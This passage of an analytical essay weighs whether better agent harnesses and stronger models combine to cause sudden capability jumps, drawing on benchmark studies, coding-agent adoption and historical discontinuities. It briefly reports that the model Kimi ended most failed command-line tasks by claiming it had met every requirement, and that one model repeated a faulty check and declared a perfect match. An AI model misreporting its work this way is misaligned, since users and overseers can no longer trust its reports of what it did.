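GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, gained least on all three benchmarks, which favours the view that better models need less support. On Terminal-Bench 4 the gains again form a hump, with mid-strength models gaining most, since DeepSeek V4 Pro solved almost nothing in either harness. The hump remains when gains are measured in log-odds. But each task had only one counted run, and GPT-6 Astra's loss of 6 points equals 4 tasks out of 63. Kimi's gain is also partly due to bad luck, because errors in the model provider's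 data stream cut off 25 of its 62 runs in PI, and Li and colleagues scored those runs as failures.

Their reading of the runs suggests that the gain from better tooling often depends on a model's specific habits rather than its overall strength. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. In 48 of the 55 cases where it did so, Kimi was issuing an edit command without the text to insert. OpenJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing, and Kimi avoided the mistake there. The separate tools would have helped a more capable model just as much if it had the same habit, and would not have helped a weaker model that lacked it.

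The harness did not fix some weaknesses. Kimi failed 45 of the Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of them it finished by reporting that it had met every requirement. OpenJiuwen asks the model to recheck its work before finishing, but this request never changed the result in the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared. Such a request helps only if the model can think of a better check. In one task, to design a simulated games console, the model compared the wrong video frames, found a perfect match and then repeated the same faulty check when asked to look again.

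In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether commercial coding products would improve its measurements. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR then resampled the results many times. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may well be slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant.

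Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon, so a tight token budget was probably not the reason. A more likely reason is that companies design products like Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond.

METR's result is decent evidence that years of product development add little to a simple harness on long software tasks that agents do alone. The two models ran in different pairs of harnesses, so the result doesn't test whether stronger models gain more from better tooling. METR also mentions preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. If that holds up, it is another case of a harness suiting a particular model.

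### Very small models

A harness can determine whether a very small model produces anything at all. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested four models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, with 0.75 billion to 4.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each model attempted 18 office and programming tasks in five harnesses, including Wang and Huang's own, Mingbird.

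In one task, the smallest model got the command for listing a folder slightly wrong when using PI. It issued the command 274 times, 273 of them identical, until the error messages filled its context window. The same model got into the same kind of loop in Mingbird, but the harness disabled the repeated command and cleared part of the history. The model then finished the task with a score of 0.79 out of 1. Switching off Mingbird's main rule against repetition lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.41, though scores on single tasks varied by almost as much between runs for that model.

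So does the harness matter more or less as these models grow? Wang and Huang calculated the answer in four ways from the same runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Best harness minus worst | The same without mini-SWE-agent | Mingbird minus goose | Mingbird minus its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1.9 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
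| 3.7 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

In the first column, harnesses appear to matter slightly more for larger models, and in the last, much less. Wang and Huang trace each apparent trend to a flaw in the measurement. These models seldom managed the reply format that Mini-SWE-agent requires, so its score stayed near zero at most sizes while the best score rose, which widened the difference. With the largest model, Mingbird and goose (another harness) both got perfect scores on many tasks, which narrowed the gap between them. The model at the 3.7 billion peak comes from a different family. Wang and Huang conclude that their data cannot settle whether harnesses matter more or less for larger models. The same flaws could easily produce an apparent trend in studies of much larger models.

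### Sorting documents

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that harnesses don't always matter. It tested nine models in five harnesses on sorting 150 piles of meeting notes, discussion threads or design proposals into folders. The best model's average score was about 27 points higher than the worst model's, but no harness moved the average by as much as one point.

The task needed only basic tools for reading, searching and moving files, which every harness supplied. The hard part was working out which groups belonged together, and the model had to do that itself. The choice of harness made the most difference to the two weakest models, whose scores varied by 5.3 and 3.4 points. The other seven varied by at most 2.3 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. This is weak evidence that better tools make up for a weaker model, and it comes from a task where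 tooling was never the limiting factor.

### The pattern by kind of work

| Kind of work | Which models gained more from the better harness | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported bugs (Hu and colleagues) | Weaker or middling ones | Fairly firm. The leaderboard decline holds in points and odds, but its comparisons are uncontrolled |
| Building programs and open-ended coding (Hu and colleagues) | Stronger ones | Tentative. Small samples, measured in points |
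| Easier research questions (Starace) | Weaker ones, among Claude models | Depends on how one treats the defect |
| Harder research questions (Starace) | Stronger Claude models when moving from ReAct, but the weakest when adding a rater to equal tools | The result with equal tools is the more reliable |
| Command-line work (Li and colleagues) | Middling or weaker ones, with large differences between individual models | Tentative. One counted run per task |
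| Office tasks with very small models (Wang and Huang) | Unclear | The answer changes with the measure |
| Sorting documents (Ou and colleagues) | The two weakest, slightly | Firm that harnesses matter little, weak on direction |

Better tooling appears to help weaker models more when the work follows a familiar routine or when the harness mainly catches mistakes. Stronger models appear to gain more on long, open-ended work, where a model has to be quite capable before it can use what the harness offers. The earlier experiments on Kaggle competitions and household tasks fit this pattern fairly well.

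The hump described in the previous section would explain most of this if its peak depends on how hard the task is. Bug reports would now be easy enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to be past the peak, while rebuilding a whole program would be hard enough that it hasn't reached the peak yet. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to fit a hump to results after seeing them. One way to test it is to check whether the benefit of an elaborate harness on ProgramBench starts to shrink as models improve, as the explanation predicts.

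Nearly all of these experiments compare one working harness with another, and even the plainest usually includes a shell. They measure the effect of making adequate tooling somewhat better. The argument for sudden jumps depends on tools that are missing altogether, such as a login the agent needs to do the job, so comparing OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent provides very little evidence about that argument.

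### An experiment that could decide it

A better test would use several sizes of model from at least two families, ranked by a measure outside the test. Wang and Huang ask for the same range of families, tasks that still challenge the strongest models, and harnesses that never leave every model scoring near zero. Each harness should keep everything in the previous one and add one component, so that it is clear which is better. One of these additions should be a tool that the task requires.

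The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose a harness multiplies one model's odds of success by 1.65 and does nothing for another's, a difference of 0.5 in log-odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need roughly 500 independent tasks for each model with and without the harness, if success rates are near 50%. Using the same tasks in all four combinations would reduce the number somewhat. None of the controlled experiments here had 500 different tasks on a single benchmark.

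The most informative step would be to match task difficulty to each model. Researchers could use preliminary runs to find tasks that each model solves about half the time in the plain harness, then measure the gain from the better harness in fresh runs. If all models gain about equally on their matched tasks, the hump is enough to explain the pattern, and tooling stays equally useful as models move on to harder work. If stronger models gain more, tooling becomes more valuable as AI advances. If they gain less, tooling does matter less as models improve.

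Long professional tasks would be a good place to test this. The tasks that Lau and colleagues collected take bankers five hours on average, and the best of the nine models they tested produced acceptable work on 16% of them. Graders check about 150 requirements per task, so even a weak model gets some credit and a strong one has plenty of room to improve.

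## Have models and tools already produced jumps together?

Most of the experiments in the previous section compared models and harnesses at a single date. Jumps happen over time, so finding out whether models and tools have produced any together requires checking what changed just before each sudden rise. The best-documented case is CORE-Bench, where testers ran several models in both an old harness and a new one.

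### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench takes its tasks from papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, an agent receives a paper's code and has to install the software the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested most models in its own harness, CORE-Agent, to give them all the same conditions. In late November 2025, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%.

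Within days, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team checked his runs and announced the new result, 78%, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Carlini had also run three older Claude models. The table gives their scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, ordered by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains this index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For CORE-Agent, the table uses each model's higher-scoring entry.

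| Model | Epoch index | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142 | 33% | 47% | +13 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144 | 51% | 42% | −9 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 | 44% | 62% | +18 | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 42% | 78% | +36 | +1.6 |

Switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by about 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by about 9, so the interaction effect between the two Opus models is about 45 points (20 of the 45 tasks), or 1.9 in log-odds. Each combination was run only once, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 28 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain an effect this large, but people looked into this comparison because it was surprising, and surprising results tend to be partly luck. Between the two Sonnet models, the interaction is only 4 points.

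The Opus scores also fit the pattern that Milgrom and Roberts described, where each change hurts alone but both together help. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent. Switching only the model or only the harness lowers the score to 42%, but switching both raises it to 78%. The two losses are less certain than the gain, because each is a difference of four tasks. The leaderboard's page on *CORE-Agent* also lists a run of Opus 4.1 with a larger reasoning budget, which scored 42%. With that run as the starting point, neither change alone affects the score, and the interaction effect falls to 36 points.

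The team then raised Opus 4.5's score again, from 78% to 95%, by correcting its own grading. To allow for small variations, it had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to that single number, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. These problems affected eight tasks, and the team removed a ninth because its data was no longer online.

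The same model's published score rose from 42% to 95% in under two weeks. About 36 of those 53 points came from changing the harness and 17 from changing the grading. The 95% can't be compared with the other scores in the table, which still use the old grading. Many of the grading errors had gone unnoticed because they affected only stronger agents, and the best agent scored about 20% when the team built the benchmark.

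### Was CORE-Bench a jump?

Before Claude Code appeared on the leaderboard, the best score in any harness had risen from 38% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 51% with Opus 4.1, released in August. That is about 2.5 points a month. At that rate, the next rise, to 78%, would have taken nearly eleven months, but it came with a model released less than four months after Opus 4.1. By the definition used here, this is a jump of about seven months, although two scores are a weak basis for estimating a trend.

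Much of the jump disappears if we use Claude Code for every model. Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 47%, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in September, and Opus 4.5 scored 78% in November. The second gain came only about two and a half months earlier than it would have at the pace of the first. Carlini presumably used a late-2025 version of Claude Code for all three models, and the version available in May may have been worse. People who had used Claude Code all year would have seen a steep rise in two steps.

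In CORE-Agent, by contrast, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored 51%, 44% and 42%, in order of release, which looks like a stall. In Claude Code, the same three models scored 42%, 62% and 78%. This is a real example of slack, but it affected leaderboard scores more than what people could do with the models, since anyone who paid for a better harness could already use one.

The team offered two hypotheses for why Opus 4.5 gained so much. One is that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, in which case the model and its harness would be complements that a developer produces together. The other is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped less capable models but hindered more capable ones. This is closer to Sutton's argument, because the gain would come from removing tooling that a strong model no longer needed.

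Results from other companies' models give some support to the second hypothesis. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 11 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch's index, but it scored 40% in CORE-Agent, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 is 8 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index and scored 27%. Greater general ability apparently did little to raise recent models' scores in CORE-Agent, including those of models that Anthropic had no part in tuning. METR found that Opus 4.5 did about as well in plain ReAct as in Claude Code, which also makes special tuning a less likely explanation.

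Neither hypothesis fits every score. Opus 4.1 was one of the stronger models of its time and got the best result in CORE-Agent, while Sonnet 4 gained from Claude Code though it isn't part of the 4.5 series. Running Opus 4.5 in a minimal harness with almost no instructions would help decide between them. A score near 78% would suggest that CORE-Agent's instructions are the problem, and one near 42% would suggest tuning.

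### Tools that came before the models

In 2023, tools for running models as autonomous agents were available before the models could use them reliably. The best known was AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March and which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly had the model break the goal into tasks, search the web, write files and choose what to do next. AutoGPT attracted a lot of interest, but users found that it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal.

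Later measurements suggest why. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the first version of GPT-4 has a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. If it failed at a constant rate, its chance of success would halve with every 3.5 minutes of work, and it would finish an hour-long task about once in 140,000 attempts. The same calculation gives 82% for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 214 minutes. Real success rates fall more slowly with task length, so GPT-4 would have done better than this calculation implies, but it still had little use for a loop that keeps a model working for hours.

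Better models seem to have made the larger difference since 2023. Recent models can fix many real software bugs using mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model less tooling than AutoGPT did. Running a recent model in the 2023 version of AutoGPT would test this directly. If it did well, the models available in 2023 were what limited AutoGPT.

No jump followed, because the models, which were the scarce input, improved in fairly small steps. METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 121 for OpenAI's o3 in April, 214 for GPT-5 in August and 320 for Opus 4.5 in November. Each step was roughly a doubling or less, which is what the gradual view predicts when the tools are already there. On CORE-Bench, by contrast, the testers replaced the whole harness at once.

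### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Many programmers describe a sudden change in coding agents at the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, dismissed agents as inadequate in October. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he still wrote 80% of his code by hand in November, and by December agents were doing 80% of the work. He warned that the agents still made subtle conceptual mistakes. In a February post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

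Many others reported similar experiences. Fowler's site has an account by a programmer with nearly four decades of experience who last wrote a line of code by hand in late 2025. LeadDev quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, calling the model releases of November and December "the tipping point". Willison has collected ten posts on the subject. One is by Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic who started with simple programs for collecting YouTube data and went on to much more ambitious projects.

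These people write about AI for a living or close to it, and each described a change after noticing it. They disagree slightly about the cause. Some credit Opus 4.5, others credit OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and Fowler's site credits Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code. If models from two companies became good enough within weeks of each other, the cause seems more likely to be a shared trend crossing a threshold than one company's breakthrough.

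The table compares the best measurements from those months with a simple extension of the earlier trend from GPT-5. The February time horizon comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the rest come from Epoch AI and METR.

| | August 2025 | November or December 2025 | February or March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
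| Expected at 14 points a year | | 154.8 | 158.1 |
| 50% time horizon, in hours | 3.6 (GPT-5) | 5.3 (Opus 4.5) | about 12 (Opus 4.6) |
| Expected if it doubles every 131 days | | 6.3 | 9.3 |

Epoch's index shows no break. Both growth rates in the table come from data that include this winter, which could hide a break. But using only the scores from before the winter gives almost the same rate for the index, about 15 points a year. Opus 4.5 scored no higher than GPT-5 had in August.

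The evidence from time horizons is less clear. Opus 4.5 was a little below the trend and Opus 4.6 was above it. But METR also found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that faster rate we would expect nearly 15 hours by February, which is more than the estimate for Opus 4.6. That estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks are that long. Cotra had forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but decided by March that this was much too low. The data are therefore consistent with some acceleration in February, but the programmers had noticed the change before then.

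Use of the agents did change pace. *Agentic Much?* (2026) tracked when 26,883 GitHub projects first showed signs of a coding agent. Adoption sped up in mid-May 2025, when several companies released coding agents, slowed from September to December, and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% of human and AI activity in December to 6.7% in March. This fourfold rise in three months is far faster than anything in the table above.

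Steady improvement past a usefulness threshold would explain this combination well. A programmer writes code by hand as long as checking and repairing an agent's work takes longer, and then hands most of the work to the agent within weeks. But adoption can also speed up for other reasons, such as enthusiastic posts by well-known programmers or a holiday that gives people time to try something new.

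Reliability on METR's tasks did not improve in November, which counts somewhat against the threshold explanation. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a discussion of METR's first estimate, notes that the length of task Opus 4.5 could finish 80% of the time was 27 minutes, compared with 32 for an OpenAI model released days earlier. If programmers had been waiting for agents that rarely fail, this length should have gone up. They may have cared more about agents that could do most of a long job, since programmers can fix the rest themselves, whereas agents get no such help on METR's tasks.

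METR's tests could also have missed an effect of the harness, because METR mostly uses its own. On CORE-Bench, people using Claude Code would have seen the failure rate fall from 38% with Sonnet 4.5 to 22% with Opus 4.5 in two months, while people using CORE-Agent would have seen no improvement. This is only one benchmark with 45 tasks, but it shows how programmers could have experienced a large improvement from a model that looked ordinary on a general index.

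### The acceleration with reasoning models

A clearer break in the trend came a year earlier, and better tooling had little to do with it. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6 on Epoch's index, up from 130 for the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, so about 13 months of progress at that rate came within three months.

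Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had also changed. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, including a straight line and several curves that bend upwards, and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it, mainly those from the following six months. On three of the measures (Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

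Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the study gives good evidence of acceleration but doesn't establish its exact shape. It also can't show that reasoning caused the acceleration. Over the same few months, developers began using more computing power per answer and much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. This training suits programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on those two subjects.

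The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on writing machine-learning programs, with five attempts and no outside tools. Progress did accelerate in contest mathematics, which a model can also do without tools, so the WeirdML result is only weak evidence that the acceleration depended on combining better models with better tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained for WeirdML's unusual conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

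So the best example of a jump in this period came from a change in the model and in the computing power it used per answer. Tools may have made this change more valuable later. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes can do more with a shell, and METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. Aschenbrenner would count reasoning as unhobbling, but it was not a missing tool that the software around the model later supplied.

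Progress seems to have sped up again in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, up from GPT-6 Astra's previous best of 169. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5 gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 is roughly five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index at about the same time, but this moved most strong models' scores by only a point or so. Bogaart and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. METR's latest time horizons are also growing faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that they were doubling about every 3.6 months.

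A possible reason is that AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The agents doing this work combine models and harnesses, so improvements in either could speed up later improvements in both. This is the feedback AI Impacts described, which produces a steep rise without any single large step.

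### Models and harnesses that ship together

CORE-Bench is unusual because it has scores for all four combinations of two models and two harnesses. After most releases, we have only the old model's score in the old harness and the new model's score in the new one. The difference between those two scores is the sum of three unknowns: the effect of the new model alone, the effect of the new harness alone, and the interaction between them.

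The new Opus model in its new harness scored 27 points higher than the old model in the old harness. The other two scores show that changing only the model lowered the score by 9 points, changing only the harness also lowered it by 9, and changing both added 45 points beyond the sum of those two effects. From the 27-point difference alone, a reasonable person could have credited the whole gain to the model, the whole gain to the harness, or half to each. More observations of the same kind would not have helped, as long as every new model arrived in a new harness.

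Developers also adjust models and tools to each other. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company optimises the harness for every new model before launch, and started this work for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before its release. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracked the built-in instructions of five coding agents from 2025 to August 2026. When developers gave a reason for a change, it usually concerned how the model behaved. Claude Code could hand work to helper agents from its first recorded version, and the other four gained this ability between June 2025 and March 2026. Programmers who felt a change that winter were therefore often using a different harness as well as a different model.

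METR's trend has a milder form of the same problem. Before the main test, METR's staff try each new model on a small set of tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix obvious faults, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the resulting trend can't show how much of the growth would remain if every model used the same harness.

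Changes to a harness between model releases are more informative. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become less intelligent in Claude Code. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the model's weights:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program look frozen.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. The model would carry on working without a record of why it had started.
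- On April 16 it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. In a broader set of tests run later, the word limit lowered one score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the harness had an effect, but there was no sign that it depended on the model. The episode is a good reason to be careful with the accounts from the previous winter, because users who can mistake a harness change for a decline in the model can presumably also mistake one for an improvement.

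Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's built-in instructions on each model separately. Publishing such results would fill in many of the missing combinations. The leaderboard's team also wants companies to name the harness behind every score they report, which most don't do. But older comparisons are getting harder to recover. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

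## What does the history of technology show?

AI agents have a track record of only a few years, so estimates of how often progress jumps have to rely on older technologies. The most thorough study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

### How often progress jumps

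The size of a jump is again the number of years by which a new data point ran ahead of the old trend. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke with it. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how each came about.

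| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | First of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition, with little demand for the ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | The cable worked for a few weeks |
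| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 | A heavier cable, after years without enough support |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris and accepted poor accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Planes finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
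| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, a critical mass and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets finally had the range |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A newly discovered class of materials |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. About 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, and on average they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

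These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. The group therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound. However, it studied some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed a few jumps.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Working mostly from the Wikipedia entries, Sempere judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps looked big, which is 24% of the technologies. Sempere then guessed that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%. The two percentages aren't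 strictly comparable, since a technology such as aviation contains many trends, but we would expect a less selective list to give a lower figure.

Neither estimate is easy to apply to AI, because the size of a jump in years depends on how slow the old trend was. The 1919 flight was only about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, but ships had improved so slowly that this equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. If METR's time horizons double every 131 days, a fourfold rise equals less than nine months of progress. A ten-year jump, AI Impacts' standard for a moderate one, would take 28 doublings, or a rise of about 250 million times. So AI could go through changes that feel enormous without meeting that standard.

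AI Impacts' method also leaves out some of the events that matter most here. If a trend stalls for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, the method records no jump. It would therefore not count a new tool that releases only enough slack to return a stalled trend to its earlier path.

### Getting across the Atlantic

AI Impacts did not record whether a missing complement caused each jump, but Grace's descriptions allow a rough sorting. Four of the ten events involve sending people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic. In each case, a technology could improve for years without affecting the record, because it couldn't yet cross the ocean.

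The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is the clearest example. Planes needed both speed and range to set the record for the fastest crossing, and early planes lacked the range. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace notes that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Instead, ships held the record while planes kept getting faster. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber across in about 16 hours in 1919, the record jumped to reflect sixteen years of improvements in plane speed.

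This closely resembles the slack described earlier. AI Impacts finds that airspeed records in general had only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. The planes of 1919 therefore put the crossing record 351 years ahead of trend even though their airspeed looks unremarkable. Once planes had the range, later jumps in the crossing record were much smaller. AI Impacts finds four more up to 1974, of 19 to 25 years each.

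Missiles had a different kind of threshold, because a ballistic missile's range depends on its speed. The missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it starts fast enough. Crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane at the time. Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first holds only partly here. Shorter-range missiles did come first and were useful weapons, but nobody could have built a slow ballistic missile that crossed the ocean.

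The telegraph already worked on land, but undersea messages required a cable that could carry a signal along the sea floor. The 1858 cable could barely do this. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) describes how a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours, partly because operators had to confirm and repeat the weak signals. One engineer raised the voltage to compensate and destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages. Without a better cable, increasing the voltage did more harm than good.

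AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump from the 1858 telegraph cable at 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, for a message of 140 characters. Grace points out that a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so for those messages there was no jump. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure, as it does with benchmark scores.

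The second cable worked properly from 1866. Most of the eight-year delay came from a lack of support rather than a lack of knowledge. Messages were flowing within about a day of the cable coming ashore. The ship that laid it, the Great Eastern, had been too large for the passenger trade and had lost money for years. Grace doubts that the ship was the missing complement, because other ships had managed to lay the first cable, though the new one was about twice as heavy.

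### Parts borrowed from other industries

James Watt's steam engine is the standard example of an invention delayed by the lack of a tool. In 1765 Watt worked out that an engine would waste far less heat if its steam condensed in a separate vessel. The design needed a piston that fitted closely inside a large cylinder, but the boring methods of the time left cylinders too uneven. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a more accurate machine for boring cannon, and soon adapted the method to make cylinders for Watt. The first commercial engines started work in 1776 and used up to three quarters less coal than ordinary older engines.

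Watt's steam engine design was ready before accurate cylinders were available, and their arrival led to a sharp improvement in fuel economy. But Watt also lacked money. His first backer went bankrupt in 1773, and Matthew Boulton, a richer manufacturer, took over the backer's share. Boulton and the new boring machine arrived within about two years of each other, so the delay wasn't due to the lack of accurate cylinders alone. The engine's effect on the economy was slow, and in 1800 water wheels still supplied more of Britain's power than steam engines did.

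The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that bottlenecks like this direct inventors' efforts. In the textile industry, the flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them. That encouraged people to invent spinning machines, which produced more yarn than weavers could handle and created demand for power looms. This supports the gradual view, since people work to make a scarce input less scarce.

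But Wilkinson built his machine for guns, and Alcock and Brown flew a plane that wartime spending had paid for. When a complement comes from another industry, its timing has little to do with how badly the industry that borrows it needs it, so a large gap can build up before it arrives.

AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, also depended on borrowed technology, in this case graphics chips developed for video games. Its basic design, the convolutional network, had been used to read handwritten characters since the 1990s. Such networks had lacked a large set of labelled photographs and enough computing power to learn from them. The ImageNet database supplied the photographs from 2009, and the graphics chips supplied the computing power.

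The best program in the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, mislabelled 28.2% of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The 2011 winner mislabelled about 26%, and AlexNet 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet's improvement equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate if errors normally fall by a fixed number of percentage points each year, four if they fall by a fixed percentage, and six if the reciprocal of the error rate rises steadily. AI Impacts requires a jump of at least ten years for a discontinuity, so it does not count AlexNet as one. By the looser definition used for CORE-Bench, three to six years would be a very large jump. However, the earlier rate is based only on the change from 2010 to 2011, which is too little data to establish a trend.

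Every team in 2010 and 2011 had the same photographs, and anyone could buy graphics chips. The last thing missing seems to have been a team willing to combine them with deep learning, a method that most of the field had given up on. This fits the idea that jumps happen where few people are working on the right problem. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* reports that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did a year later. Accuracy then kept rising faster than before.

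Progress often speeds up after a jump, so a jump may be the start of a faster trend instead of a one-off gain. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and recommends checking it before relying on it. One example of faster progress is superconductors, where the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 jump, compared with 0.41 before.

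### Electric motors in factories

Electrification is the best-known case of a technology that had to wait for its complements, and it shows a much slower pattern. The economist Paul David made it famous in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", where he used it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites his figures showing that by 1900, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, and only 3% of homes had electric light.

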